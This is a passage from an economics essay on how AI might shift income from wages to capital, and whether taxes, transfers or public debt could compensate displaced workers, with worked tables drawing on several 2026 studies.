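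Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objected that the essay treats several separate questions as one, including how easily machines replace workers and how fast equipment wears out. Wear matters because the capital share of GDP includes income that only replaces worn-out equipment, so a rising share overstates the income available to share out. Suppose a company buys $100 of AI chips, earns $40 from them in a year after other costs, and sees their value fall by $30. The capital share counts the full $40, but $30 of that only makes up for the chips' lost value. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose about 30% of their value a year, against a traditional rule of thumb of 5% to 10% for capital in general.

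### Why some income might stay with workers

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) showed that capital's share of income need not approach 100% even if automation never stops. Automating a task moves income from workers to the owners of machines. But it also makes the products cheaper, which can shift spending towards work that still needs people, as it did when farms mechanised.

For example, suppose a society spends $60 on things machines make and $40 on things people do. The machine-made things halve in price, but buyers want no more of them, so they now spend $30 on those and $70 on human work. If machines then take over half of that human work, the split becomes $65 to $35, close to where it started. This can go on for as long as some necessary work remains for people. Trammell and Patel accept the logic and agree that the labour share could even rise while labour remains a bottleneck, but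 they expect the bottleneck to disappear.

The labour share might not disappear if customers value having a human do the work. If people always spent 30% of their income on human teachers, nurses and musicians, the labour share could not fall far below 30%, however good machines became. Trammell and Patel reply that it could still disappear without machines replacing every performer or athlete, as long as the machine alternatives are good enough that people don't shift their spending to the human versions as the machine versions become plentiful.

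In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) is also sceptical, and asks whether a patient would insist on a human therapist if an AI as skilled as the world's best therapists were available at any hour. Evidence about today's customers can't easily settle this, because they have never had that choice. Even if people kept preferring human service, a displaced accountant would benefit only if he could provide it.

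Restrepo, an economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, agrees that the labour share would go to zero but disputes that this would make workers as a group poorer. In his model, AI can do any job given enough computing power, and the supply of computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, which need not. AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work. Some supplementary work may be left entirely to people, but only because it isn't worth using computing power on.

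A worker's pay then depends on the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job. If an AI system could do a nurse's job with $80,000 of computing a year, no employer would pay her more than that. Her pay could stay near $80,000 even if the economy grew tenfold.

To show that total pay would still exceed its level before AI, Restrepo imagines moving a cross-section of workers to a zone without AI, where they produce what they used to. A competitive economy already arranges its workers to produce as much as possible, so moving them can't raise total output. Their work must therefore be worth at least as much in the AI economy as what they would produce in the zone. The proof assumes that human skill and computing power are the only scarce resources. If the AI economy bids up the price of land and energy, people in the zone can no longer afford to produce as they did. Restrepo thinks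 AI would limit this problem by expanding the supply of both.

The result also concerns workers' combined pay, so individuals can lose badly. In Restrepo's model, people move gradually to other tasks when computing power limits automation. When software is the constraint, a breakthrough can suddenly automate a task. Workers whose skills are still scarce then earn a temporary premium, while those who have just lost their last protected task take an immediate pay cut. Even on his account, most of the extra income goes to the owners of computing power, so money for displaced workers would have to come largely from them.

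### What the labour-share figures show so far

The American labour share is at its lowest since records began in 1947. It fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*) to 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*) and 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026, *Productivity and Costs*).

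AI can't explain most of the fall since 2000, because most of it came well before ChatGPT. Phillips shows the share staying mostly between 54% and 57% from 2010 onwards. The recent drop below 53% is consistent with AI lowering the share, but the statistics do not separate AI from other causes.

The series covers businesses outside farming, which produce about 76% of GDP. It leaves out government, non-profit organisations and owner-occupied housing, so it isn't comparable with the 60% in Tabarrok's calculation. Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose by 2.4%, while hourly pay, after inflation, rose by 0.7%, less than a third as fast. Profits grew faster. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in an earlier release that profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 17.8% in the year to the second quarter.

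### Cheap for whom?

Supporters of the growth argument want AI to be cheap so that it spreads through the economy, and they also want large gains that governments can tax. These goals partly conflict. Suppose five people would pay up to $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20 for an AI service that costs $10 per customer to provide. Competing firms would push the price down to $10. A single firm would make the most money by charging $60.

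| Market | Price | Buyers | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many competing firms | $10 | 5 | $0 | $250 | $250 |
| One firm | $60 | 3 | $150 | $60 | $210 |

Competition creates the larger gain, but all of it goes to consumers as surplus, which is not taxed. A 20% tax on profit would raise $30 from the single firm and nothing from the competitors. With a single firm, however, two of the five customers go without AI.

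The conflict is milder when the buyers are businesses, as they mostly are for Anthropic. According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, about 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 accounted for 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026. When AI gets cheaper, these customers' profits rise first, and a government can tax those profits until competition forces the businesses to pass the savings on to households.

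If past innovations are a guide, most of the gain from AI will probably be passed on. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators had kept only about 2.2% of the value their innovations created in the American economy between 1948 and 2001. They kept roughly 7% at first, and their extra profits then faded by about 20% a year. On that pattern, AI's makers would keep about $2.20 of every $100 of value it created, and a tax that took all of their extra profit would raise no more than that.

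AI may not match Nordhaus's average, which he inferred from economy-wide profits and productivity, so particular industries could have kept much more of the gains. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, notes that AI systems are expensive to develop but cheap to copy, which favours large firms and could leave a few of them dominant. However, the 280-fold fall in the price of using a GPT-3.5-class model is consistent with strong competition.

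AI companies do not yet appear to be earning monopoly profits. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* reported that OpenAI had $6.7 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue and made a small operating profit. Anthropic's revenue a year earlier had been $787 million, according to Fortune (2026).

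Much of this money goes to the owners of computing equipment. According to Sacra, Anthropic spent about 58 cents of every dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, up from 48 cents in the second. The company attributed the fall in its margin mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, an example of suppliers taking a larger share when capacity is short. It also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter, but $21.9 billion of that was a non-cash charge for changes in the value of its financing instruments.

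Early losses are a poor guide to AI companies' later profits, because the companies are spending heavily to build their systems and win customers. Founders and investors can also become very rich before the companies make a profit, because share prices reflect expected future profits. A tax on this year's profits doesn't apply to that wealth.

Owners of land and natural resources could also gain, though perhaps less than one might expect. Trammell and Patel estimate that about 5% of worldwide income goes to natural resources, and they see few signs of that share rising. The share is much higher if urban land is included. They expect most income to go to natural resources only in a distant future in which solar panels and robot factories fill the world.

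### What a displaced household buys

Most people who benefited from lower prices in Nordhaus's period had wages to spend. Someone who has just lost a job benefits from a price cut only if she still buys the product. AI could make legal letters, tax returns, tutoring and software very cheap, but most families spend little on these.

In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2023 spending survey, housing, including energy bills, took about 33% of the average household budget, transport 17%, food 13% and healthcare 8%. If a household's income falls by 40%, the cost of what it buys must also fall by 40% for the household to be no worse off. If housing costs stayed the same, everything else would have to become about 60% cheaper. If transport and healthcare costs also stayed the same, the rest would have to become about 95% cheaper.

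Robots might eventually reduce the cost of building a house, though not the cost of the land under it. If house prices fell, tenants would benefit, but owners would lose much of their savings. A mortgage payment fixed in dollars doesn't fall with other prices, and it becomes harder to meet when pay falls.

AI could take over much of the paperwork in healthcare and help with diagnosis, but people will still have to wash and feed patients until capable robots are cheap. The price of that care depends on care workers' pay. Higher wages elsewhere would raise the price, because employers would be competing for staff. A large influx of displaced workers into care jobs would hold the price down by lowering care workers' pay.

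AI could raise or lower energy bills. Data centres compete with households for electricity, and new power stations and grid connections take years to build, so bills may rise first, even if AI later helps produce cheaper power.

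## Could those who gain compensate those who lose?

Lower prices alone are unlikely to make up for a lost wage, so most displaced workers would need money from people who gain from AI. The compensation test asks whether the winners gain enough to pay. Take an invented economy in which AI raises total income from 100 to 103:

| | Before AI | After AI | After a transfer of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losers | 30 | 24 | 30 |
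| Winners | 70 | 79 | 73 |
| Total | 100 | 103 | 103 |

The winners could fully compensate the losers, who are down 6. The winners have gained 9, which is the economy's growth of 3 plus the 6 that used to go to the losers. Repaying that 6 would take about 7.6% of their new income and still leave them 3 better off than before. A government that taxed away all the growth, but nothing more, could repay only half the loss.

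Taxing only the growth may therefore not raise enough to compensate the losers. If the government takes a quarter of all income, growth raises its revenue by 0.75, an eighth of what it would take to repay them in full. To repay them in full, the government has to tax income that moved from losers to winners, which means raising the winners' tax rate or cutting other spending.

### Passing the test and paying the money

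Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed the test in 1939. Almost every policy harms somebody, and economists had no accepted way to weigh one person's happiness against another's. Kaldor's example, according to *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which helped people who bought bread and hurt landowners. He thought an economist need only show that the repeal passed the test, and that whether to pay the landowners was a political question.

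The invented economy passes the test as soon as AI arrives, but it reaches a Pareto improvement only when the winners pay the losers the 6. Until then the losers are a fifth poorer. Many workers who lost jobs to imports have likewise been left poorer. Vilfredo Pareto, after whom economists named the improvement, seems to have wanted actual payment. Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999) document that he argued in 1894 that compensation should count in policy only if it is carried out.

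Hicks knew that governments usually hadn't compensated the people hurt by economic change. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (1939), he wrote that "economic progress has accumulated a roll of victims", and urged economists to consider each reform together with a way to compensate those it harmed. But he didn't think compensation was always due. He thought one argument against it, that people should have allowed for the risk, was probably decisive for ordinary changes such as inventions. That argument is harsh on someone who trained as a translator in 2005, but more reasonable for a student choosing the job today.

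The test also has a logical flaw, which Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941. When a change makes some goods more plentiful and others scarcer, the test can approve both the change and its reversal. This could happen if AI made legal advice abundant but left households with less electricity. Paul Samuelson showed in 1950 that, for related reasons, a rise in real national income does not prove that society could make everyone better off. The problem does not arise if the economy has only one consumer good, as in many economic models.

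### When progress can leave everyone better off

Korinek and Stiglitz set out the conditions under which technical progress can benefit everybody. In the ideal case, people could insure themselves against a new technology before knowing whether it would help or hurt them. The insurers would then transfer money from those who gained to those who lost, but office workers cannot buy such insurance against AI.

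Without that insurance, everyone can still gain if markets work well and the government can move money from winners to losers at no cost. If moving money is costly, everyone can gain only if the cost is smaller than the surplus. If the government cannot redistribute at all, the losers remain worse off and have good reason to oppose the technology.

Korinek and Stiglitz also suggest funding compensation by taxing the windfall that owners of other inputs to production, such as land, can receive when machines replace workers. Taxing income from something in fixed supply does not reduce the supply, so this transfer would be close to costless. Where open redistribution is politically impossible, they propose shorter patents, which would pass some of the innovators' gains to consumers sooner but weaken the incentive to innovate.

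### Three kinds of worker

The pattern in the invented example, with losses larger than growth, can arise even when markets work perfectly. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, built a model in which it does. Their economy has one industry that makes AI and another that uses it to make everything else, and three kinds of worker:

- Replaceable workers do tasks that AI can also do, such as customer service or routine coding. Some of them can also help to build AI, for instance by checking its output.
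- AI builders, such as software architects and researchers, make AI, but other firms need them too.
- Other workers, such as nurses and teachers, neither build AI nor compete with it. Their pay rises in line with GDP.

Jackson and Kanik then make AI steadily more productive and follow everyone's pay past two thresholds. Below the first, AI that can do a clerk's work costs more than the clerk, so nobody uses it. At the first threshold the costs are equal, and firms begin to switch. By the second, all the replaceable workers have moved from other industries into making AI. In one of Jackson and Kanik's illustrations, AI has to become about 73% more productive to get from the first threshold to the second.

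Between the thresholds, clerks' pay falls because the price of AI caps it, just as the cost of computing caps the nurse's pay in Restrepo's model. Suppose only engineers build AI, and one engineer can build enough to do the work of two clerks. An engineer must then earn twice as much as a clerk. If engineers earned less, AI firms could profit by hiring more of them and would bid up their pay. If one engineer can replace four clerks, engineers' pay rises and clerks' pay falls until the ratio is four to one.

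Output rises throughout, since an engineer who builds AI gets more clerical work done than before. Nobody is unemployed in the model, and displaced clerks move to tasks that AI has not taken over, but at lower pay.

Growth is small at first because, by Hulten's theorem, the gain depends on AI's share of GDP, which starts at zero. But pay falls immediately for every clerk, including those whose employers have bought no AI. If clerks and engineers are equally numerous and equally important to production, a 10% improvement in AI beyond the first threshold raises output by about 0.1% and cuts clerks' pay by nearly 5%. This resembles the "so-so" automation described earlier, in which firms replace workers but save very little.

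Retraining doesn't narrow the pay gap in this model. If some clerks become engineers, AI gets cheaper to build and firms use more of it, until the ratio of engineers' pay to clerks' pay is back where it was. The people who retrain still benefit, because they now earn an engineer's wage.

Past the second threshold, replaceable workers' pay starts to rise again. In the same illustration, their share of GDP falls from a third to a sixth during the transition and then stays there. Growth alone restores their old pay only once output has doubled, which would take about 14 years at 5% growth. If AI can also replace the clerks who help to build it, the second threshold disappears and the pay gap between clerks and engineers keeps widening.

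### How high the tax would have to be

Jackson and Kanik leave the nurses and teachers, who gain without help, out of the tax calculation. The table applies their formulas to an economy with equal numbers of clerks and engineers, who start on equal pay. Only the engineers build AI. A productivity of 1 is the first threshold. The government taxes engineers' pay and gives all the revenue to the clerks.

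| AI productivity | Output | Clerks' pay before transfers | Engineers' pay before tax | Tax to keep clerks at their old pay | Tax to share gains equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 100.1 | 47.7 | 52.4 | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 106.1 | 35.4 | 70.7 | 20.7% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 125 | 25 | 100 | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| 9 | 166.7 | 16.7 | 150 | 22.2% | 44.4% |
| 100 | 505 | 5 | 500 | 9.0% | 49.5% |

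The tax on engineers' pay needed to keep clerks at their old pay rises to 25% and then falls. Early on, clerks' losses grow faster than engineers' pay. Later, clerks' pay has little further to fall while engineers' pay keeps rising, so a smaller share of it covers the losses.

Until AI productivity has quadrupled, the clerks' losses exceed the growth in output. When productivity has doubled, for example, output is up by 6.1 but clerks have lost 14.6. Engineers have gained 20.7, which is enough to cover the clerks' losses.

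To share the gains equally, the tax must keep rising as the gap between the groups widens. At a productivity of 4, each group would end up with 62.5, a quarter more than before AI. Keeping clerks at exactly 50 is much less generous than it sounds. If pay would have grown by 2% a year without AI, a clerk held at her old pay for ten years ends up with 18% less than she would have had.

So growth eventually makes it easier to protect people from an absolute loss, but not from falling behind others. The timing also matters for plans that phase in redistribution as the economy grows. Altman's 2021 plan, for example, would apply its full tax rates once output had risen by 50%. By that point in the table, clerks would have lost 62% of their pay before any transfers.

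### Why a tax on AI profits starts too small

The competing AI companies in Jackson and Kanik's model make no profit, so a profit tax would raise nothing from them. Jackson and Kanik also consider a single company that controls all AI. It charges a higher price, which slows the transition, so clerks lose less, engineers gain less, and total output is lower than under competition.

Near the first threshold, a profit tax alone still cannot cover the clerks' losses. The monopolist's profit is its margin on each sale multiplied by the number of sales, and both start at zero, while the clerks' loss spreads across the whole occupation from the beginning. In the economy in the table, when AI productivity has doubled, the monopolist's profit is about 3 and the clerks' loss about 8, so even a tax that took nearly all the profit would cover less than two-fifths of the loss. In Jackson and Kanik's simulation,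 profit catches up with the loss only when AI is about 5.9 times as productive as at the first threshold. Until then, the government would have to tax the engineers as well.

Jackson and Kanik resolve the conflict between cheap AI and taxable profits by choosing competition and taxing the engineers. Total income is higher than under a monopoly, so engineers have more left even after paying to keep clerks at their old level. But the government must be willing to tax a group that includes many middle-class employees.

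In the competitive version of the model, engineers receive all the gains only because there is no other scarce input. Jackson and Kanik say readers should interpret their tax broadly, as one that could also fall on the owners of scarce computing equipment, energy or land. Much of the money may go to the owners of computing equipment, since AI companies spend so much of their revenue on it.

### Retraining, incentives and finding the losers

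Jackson and Kanik leave out the cost of retraining and the time it takes to find a new job. This matters because the total income available after AI arrives includes what the losers still earn. In the example at the start of this section, they still earned 24. If a third of that disappears for a year while some of them look for work, total income falls to 95, and the winners' gain of 9 cannot cover the losers' loss of 14. The economy fails the compensation test that year, even if it passes easily later. A government could borrow to cover the shortfall if lenders expect the recovery.

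The model also leaves out new kinds of work that AI might create. Jackson and Kanik acknowledge this and cite research by Althoff and Reichardt on how AI could let less skilled workers do tasks that used to require more skill. That could reduce the losses, though some of the gain would come at the expense of the skilled workers who do those tasks now.

In this model, taxes don't reduce output, because people work the same amount whatever the tax rate. But Hicks insisted that any output lost through compensation must count against the reform. In the example, the government has to transfer 6 and the economy has grown by 3, so each dollar transferred can reduce output by up to 50 cents before the winners are worse off than without AI.

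Higher growth therefore allows for more waste in the compensation. For the clerks and engineers in the table, the limit is about 5 cents per dollar at a productivity of 1.1, 41 cents at 2 and a full dollar at 4. Compensation has to be most efficient at the start of the transition, when a government has had the least time to design it.

Some taxes would be a poor way to fund compensation. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) simulates a tax on automation and finds that firms respond by automating less, which leaves less to tax. A tax high enough to stop automation completely may still protect some jobs, but it raises no money to support anyone.

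*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) warns that generous income replacement may weaken workers' incentive to retrain or change occupation, and suggests combining short-term payments with longer-term retraining. It also considers a tax on automation whose revenue goes back to firms as a lump sum. This restores the firms' profits but gives displaced workers none of the revenue.

A government also has to know whom to pay. In Jackson and Kanik's model, it knows what kind of worker each person is, but in reality the people who lose out are much harder to identify. Many would keep their jobs but see their pay fall, so wage insurance that starts with a layoff would miss them. A graduate whom nobody hires has no previous wage to insure. It also isn't always clear that AI caused the loss, as with the recent fall in the hiring of young people.

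The government could avoid having to identify the losers by taxing all income at a single rate and paying everyone the same amount. Suppose the losers in the example make up 30% of the population. Each percentage point of tax raises 1.03. The losers pay 0.24 of that and receive 0.309, so they gain only 0.069. Bringing them back to 30 would take a tax rate of about 87%, compared with 7.6% if the government could tax only the winners and pay only the losers.

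## Does faster growth bring in enough public money under existing rules?

A legislature might not vote for tax rates like those. Even then, the government would collect some of the gains through existing taxes. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated how much this would help the US federal government over 30 years. They started from a CBO projection in which federal debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056, and added four AI boom scenarios, leaving tax and benefit laws unchanged.

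Debt is a useful measure here because it shows whether growth brings in more money than existing programmes need. If it does, the government borrows less, and it could have spent the difference on displaced workers instead.

In the first scenario, AI raises annual TFP growth in nonfarm businesses from 1.1% to 1.6%, and everyone's income rises in proportion. The second has the same growth, but all the extra income goes to the richest fifth of people. The third adds job losses, with about 3 million people out of work because of AI at any given time. By comparison, Chinese imports cost the United States 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007. In the fourth, the boost to TFP growth is twice as large, many more people lose their jobs permanently, and only owners of capital gain.

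| Scenario | Extra TFP growth per year | Extra GDP after 30 years | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Cut in debt (points of GDP) | Debt in 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO projection | None | None | None | n/a | n/a | 175% |
| 1. Everyone gains | 0.5 points | 16% | None | Everyone, in proportion | 39 | 136% |
| 2. Inequality rises | 0.5 points | 16% | None | Richest fifth, through pay and capital | 49 | 126% |
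| 3. Jobs are lost, new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 16% | 2% | Richest fifth, through pay and capital | 49 | 126% |
| 4. Capital wins | 1 point | 35% | 6% | Richest fifth, through capital only | 49 | 126% |

Debt ends well above today's level in all four scenarios. It falls further in the second than in the first because richer people pay higher tax rates. Federal taxes average 25.9% of income for the richest fifth of households and 20.6% for all households.

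The second and third scenarios have the same result because Dynan and colleagues assume that remaining workers make up for the lost labour, for instance by working longer hours. If output fell along with employment, debt would not fall as much. Dynan and colleagues also leave out the extra benefits that displaced workers would claim under existing rules. The 49 points therefore include the tax on AI's gains but almost none of what job displacement would cost the government.

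### How growth reduces debt

The debt ratio, which is debt divided by GDP, changes each year by roughly

deficit before interest + (interest rate − growth rate) × debt ratio

with the deficit measured as a share of GDP. Faster growth affects this sum in four ways:

- Revenue rises slightly faster than GDP. Tax thresholds go up with prices at most, so rising incomes push people into higher brackets. After 30 years this adds only 0.14% of GDP to annual revenue.
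- Spending rises more slowly than GDP.
- Existing debt shrinks relative to the economy. A debt equal to 100% of GDP would be only 86% if GDP were 16% larger.
- Interest rates rise, which makes new borrowing more expensive. CBO expects them to rise by about as much as TFP growth does, which would cancel much of the gain on existing debt. If they did not rise at all, debt in the first scenario would be another 12 points lower.

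Slower growth in spending accounts for 30 of the 39 points in the first scenario. Higher revenue relative to GDP accounts for 2, and the combined effect of a larger GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt accounts for the other 7.

Some of the lag in spending is written into law. Social Security, the public pension, bases a new retiree's first payment on wages but then raises it only with prices. If AI makes wages grow by an extra 0.5% a year, after 20 years wages will be about 10% higher than they would have been, but someone who retired at the start will receive the same pension as without AI. Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, also costs less relative to GDP because fewer people are poor enough to qualify.

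The rest of the lag depends more on how CBO makes its projections. Congress decides each year how much to spend on defence, research, education, job training and much else. CBO assumes that this discretionary spending will rise only with inflation for the first ten years. With the extra growth, this spending would fall from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.5% in 2056. Dynan and colleagues get 4.5% only after softening CBO's method, which would give 4.0%.

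They call the improvement in the budget "at least partly illusory" because Congress has rarely behaved this way. Revenue, discretionary spending outside defence, and spending on benefits other than Social Security and the main health programmes have shown no trend as shares of GDP for six decades. If all spending before interest kept up with GDP, only about 9 of the 39 points would remain. That estimate is probably too low, since Social Security spending will lag GDP unless Congress votes to stop it. But achieving the full 39 would take decades of unusual restraint.

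In the first scenario, most of the room in the budget comes from pensioners, public services and poorer households getting a smaller share of a larger economy. They need not end up poorer than today, and the government could use the savings to support displaced workers. But some of the savings would come from job training those workers might need.

### Why twice the growth brings in no more money

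The fourth scenario has twice as much extra growth as the second, but debt falls by the same 49 points. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the government would tax the new capital income at about 15%, compared with 25.9% for the mix of pay and capital income in the second scenario.

Suppose GDP in 2056 would be 100 without the AI boom and 135 with it. The Tax Foundation's *Can Tax Increases Fix the National Debt?* reports projected federal revenue of 18.8% of GDP for that year.

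| | Tax of 25.9% on the extra income | Tax of 15% on the extra income |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue without the boom | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Tax on the extra 35 | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| Total revenue | 27.9 | 24.1 |
| Revenue as a share of the new GDP | 20.6% | 17.8% |

At the lower rate, the government collects 28% more than it would have without the boom. But GDP is 35% larger, so revenue falls as a share of GDP. If the government's costs rose as fast as GDP, the boom would leave it with a larger deficit.

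The two totals differ by 3.8, or about 2.8% of the new GDP. The gap grows from zero, so it averages about 1.4% of GDP a year and adds up to roughly 42 points of debt over 30 years. That is close to the 45-point difference Dynan and colleagues found. If the richest fifth received the same gains through both pay and capital, debt would fall by 94 points instead of 49, to 81% of GDP, which is below today's level.

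The 15% is a rough estimate. A new investment that earns just enough to be worth making is taxed at about 6% if it is equipment, or 21% if it is a building, and Dynan and colleagues use 10% for the two together. They use 28% for unusually high profits and income from existing assets, because the company pays 21% and its shareholders then pay about 9% of what is left. They assume that half of AI income falls into each group, which gives 19%, and reduce this to 15% to allow for tax evasion.

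If all the income came from new investments taxed at 10%, debt would fall by only about 28 points by the same calculation. If it all came from unusually high profits, the tax rate would be slightly above 25.9% before any evasion, and the government would lose nothing from the shift of income to capital. Existing tax rules therefore collect far more from a few dominant companies than from many competing ones that earn ordinary returns on their chips.

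Korinek and Lockwood describe a more extreme possibility in an article for Brookings. If AI systems ran companies and reinvested most of the surplus in data centres and power stations, those companies might report little taxable profit. The economy could then grow very fast while producing very little tax revenue.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, is less worried. It calculates that labour's share of income would have to fall from 57% to about 52% in a single year before tax revenue fell below the previous year's level, and that growth would make up the loss a year later. A drop that sudden is unlikely. Even in the official figures for businesses outside farming, where the share has fallen much further since 2000, the average decline is only about 0.4 percentage points a year. However, matching the previous year's revenue is a weak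 test, because revenue can rise and still fall behind GDP, as it does in one of the two columns of the table above.

### Programmes that depend on wages

The shift from wages to capital would be hardest on Social Security and Medicare, the health programme for older people, because both rely heavily on payroll taxes. These taxes come to roughly 15% of a worker's pay, including the employer's half, and the Social Security part applies only to pay up to an annual limit.

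Suppose AI replaces a clerk who earns $60,000, and her salary becomes profit for the firm's owners. The payroll taxes on her job were about $9,000. A 15% tax on the new profit also raises $9,000, but that money goes into the general budget instead of the funds that pay pensions and hospital bills. Congress would have to pass a law to transfer money to those funds to make up the shortfall. The government also loses the income tax she paid.

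Dynan and colleagues leave this shift of existing wages to capital income out of their fourth scenario, reasoning that displaced workers may be low-paid and so taxed on their income at close to the rate on capital. Low pay seems less likely if AI replaces accountants and programmers, and the reasoning doesn't account for payroll taxes. If the 6% of workers who lose their jobs earned average pay, and wages would otherwise be 60% of GDP, the two programmes would lose about 0.5% of GDP a year by the end of the period. The Social Security trust fund, which covers the gap between payroll taxes and pensions, is already on course to run out in the early 2030s.

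### How fast would be fast enough?

All four scenarios have much slower growth than Khosla or Amodei expects. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Don't Count on Growth to Fix the Debt* (2026) estimates that growth of 3.3% a year, rather than the 1.8% CBO projects, would hold debt at 100% of GDP until 2036. Growth of 4.4% would bring the deficit down to 3% of GDP by then, and 7.2% would balance the budget. The committee, which campaigns for lower deficits, adds that growth would have to be significantly faster if most of the gains went to capital.

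CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, gave a higher figure in October 2026. He said it was "probably not plausible" that a strong economy alone could steady the debt, and estimated that real growth would have to reach 5% to 6% to do so (Ma, 2026). He warned that this was a back-of-the-envelope number. It assumes interest rates of 4% to 5% and growth of 7% to 8% before adjusting for inflation, so growth exceeds the interest rate by about 3 points. With debt at 100% of GDP, that gap would offset a deficit before interest of about 3% of GDP under the formula above.

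CBO's *By the Numbers* (2026) projects that interest rates will exceed economic growth in the early 2030s, with ten-year government bonds at 4.4% and nominal growth at about 3.8% (1.8% real growth plus about 2% inflation). Swagel said that CBO's next forecast would include more growth from AI, but not enough to fix the deficit.

Growth could reach the lower estimates. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists expected growth of 3.3%, the committee's threshold, if AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030. If growth reached 5% and the gains were widely shared, the government would have a good deal of new money. But growth that only holds the debt steady leaves no money for new programmes. The government could still borrow to support people through a short transition, as it did in 2020, though borrowing is a poor way to pay for lasting income support.

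Two other studies also find that job losses would use up part of the gain. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reported on modelling by the Budget Lab at Yale, in which debt levels off relative to GDP if productivity grows strongly without mass unemployment. If many people lose their jobs and the government helps them, the budget still improves, but by less.

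Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, modelled a once-in-a-generation productivity boom. Such a boom would normally cut the annual deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2% within ten years, but they found that an AI boom could deliver less than half of that improvement. Displaced workers would claim more income support, and income would move from pay to more lightly taxed capital. Interest rates could rise, and an AI arms race could push up defence spending. Finally, if AI helps people live longer, they will collect pensions and Medicare for longer.

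### If machines can make plenty, does the money matter?

Some economists think governments needn't worry about debt if AI takes most jobs. The Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR 2024), a progressive think tank in Washington, argued that fears about the deficit and fears about AI contradict each other. A government that issues its own currency can always create more of it, but inflation follows when total spending exceeds what the economy can produce. If machines can produce so much that nobody needs human workers, there should be plenty to buy, and the government can "just print the money". An ageing population would not be a problem either, since machines could provide what retired people need.

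Musk's case for a universal high income rests on the same idea and is partly right. In the fourth scenario, the economy produces 35% more with 6% fewer workers, so it could physically feed and house the people who lost their jobs. But those people lack the income to buy what the machines make.

But people can be out of work while machines are in full use. Suppose the economy can produce 135, and the owners of capital and the remaining workers want to buy only 125. The government could print 10 and give it to displaced workers, and prices need not rise. If the owners spend the other 10, perhaps on more data centres, the displaced workers compete for goods that already have buyers. Prices rise, so everyone else's income buys less. The displaced workers still gain, but other people pay through inflation instead of a tax.

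So the argument depends on how much the owners spend. Rich people tend to save a larger share of their income, and Dynan and colleagues accept that in their fourth scenario demand could fall persistently short. If it did, CEPR would be largely right, and the government could support displaced workers with borrowed or newly created money at little cost to anyone else.

There is little sign of such a shortfall in 2026. Ma reported that long-term interest rates had reached their highest level in 24 years, partly because AI companies were borrowing heavily. Inflation was also high because of oil prices. AI is adding to the competition for savings, electricity and chips, and a government that printed money now would add to it too.

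While savings are scarce, public debt also hurts workers, because government borrowing leaves less money for private investment, which slows the growth of productivity and wages. The Center for American Progress' *The Nation's Rising Debt Is a Mounting Problem* estimated that rising debt could leave the average worker's pay about $4,200 lower by 2055 than it would otherwise be. This estimate wouldn't apply in an economy with more savings than anyone wanted to invest, but debt could still hold down pay in the years before the United States reached that point.

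Abundance is also likely to be uneven. Newly created money would push up the price of whatever remained scarce, such as land and personal care, even if software and legal advice were nearly free.

CEPR's forecast is milder than its argument about printing money. It expects AI to reduce the demand for lawyers, accountants and engineers gradually, and it expects lower prices to create jobs elsewhere. It also says workers are not guaranteed a share of the gains, because government rules decide who gets them. Patents and copyrights, for instance, let AI companies charge more than they could if anyone could copy their software. CEPR would raise the minimum wage and shorten the working week. A higher minimum wage would not help someone without a job, but a shorter week might if employers hired displaced workers to cover the missing hours.

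## Could new taxes or public shareholdings collect the gains?

Under current rules, the US government would collect only about 15% of the extra income that AI brings to owners of capital. To collect more, it could raise taxes on capital and profits, tax consumer spending, tax the use of AI, or own shares in companies.

### Taxing capital and profits

Suppose, as in the most extreme scenario by Dynan and colleagues, AI makes the economy 35% larger after 30 years and owners of capital receive the whole increase. Every ten percentage points of extra tax on that increase would raise about 2.6% of GDP a year, roughly what the United States spent on unemployment benefits in 2020. This assumes the owners keep investing as much as before.

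Whether a tax discourages investment depends on which part of investors' income it hits. In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) separate the normal return, the least an investor will accept for putting up the money, from rent, which is anything above that. A tax on rent stops no projects, because the investor would have gone ahead for less.

An ordinary income tax falls on both the return an investor requires and any profit above it. Suppose an investor wants at least 6% a year after tax and could build a data centre that earns 10%. She would still build it if the government took 30% of the income, leaving her 7%, but not if it took half, leaving her 5%.

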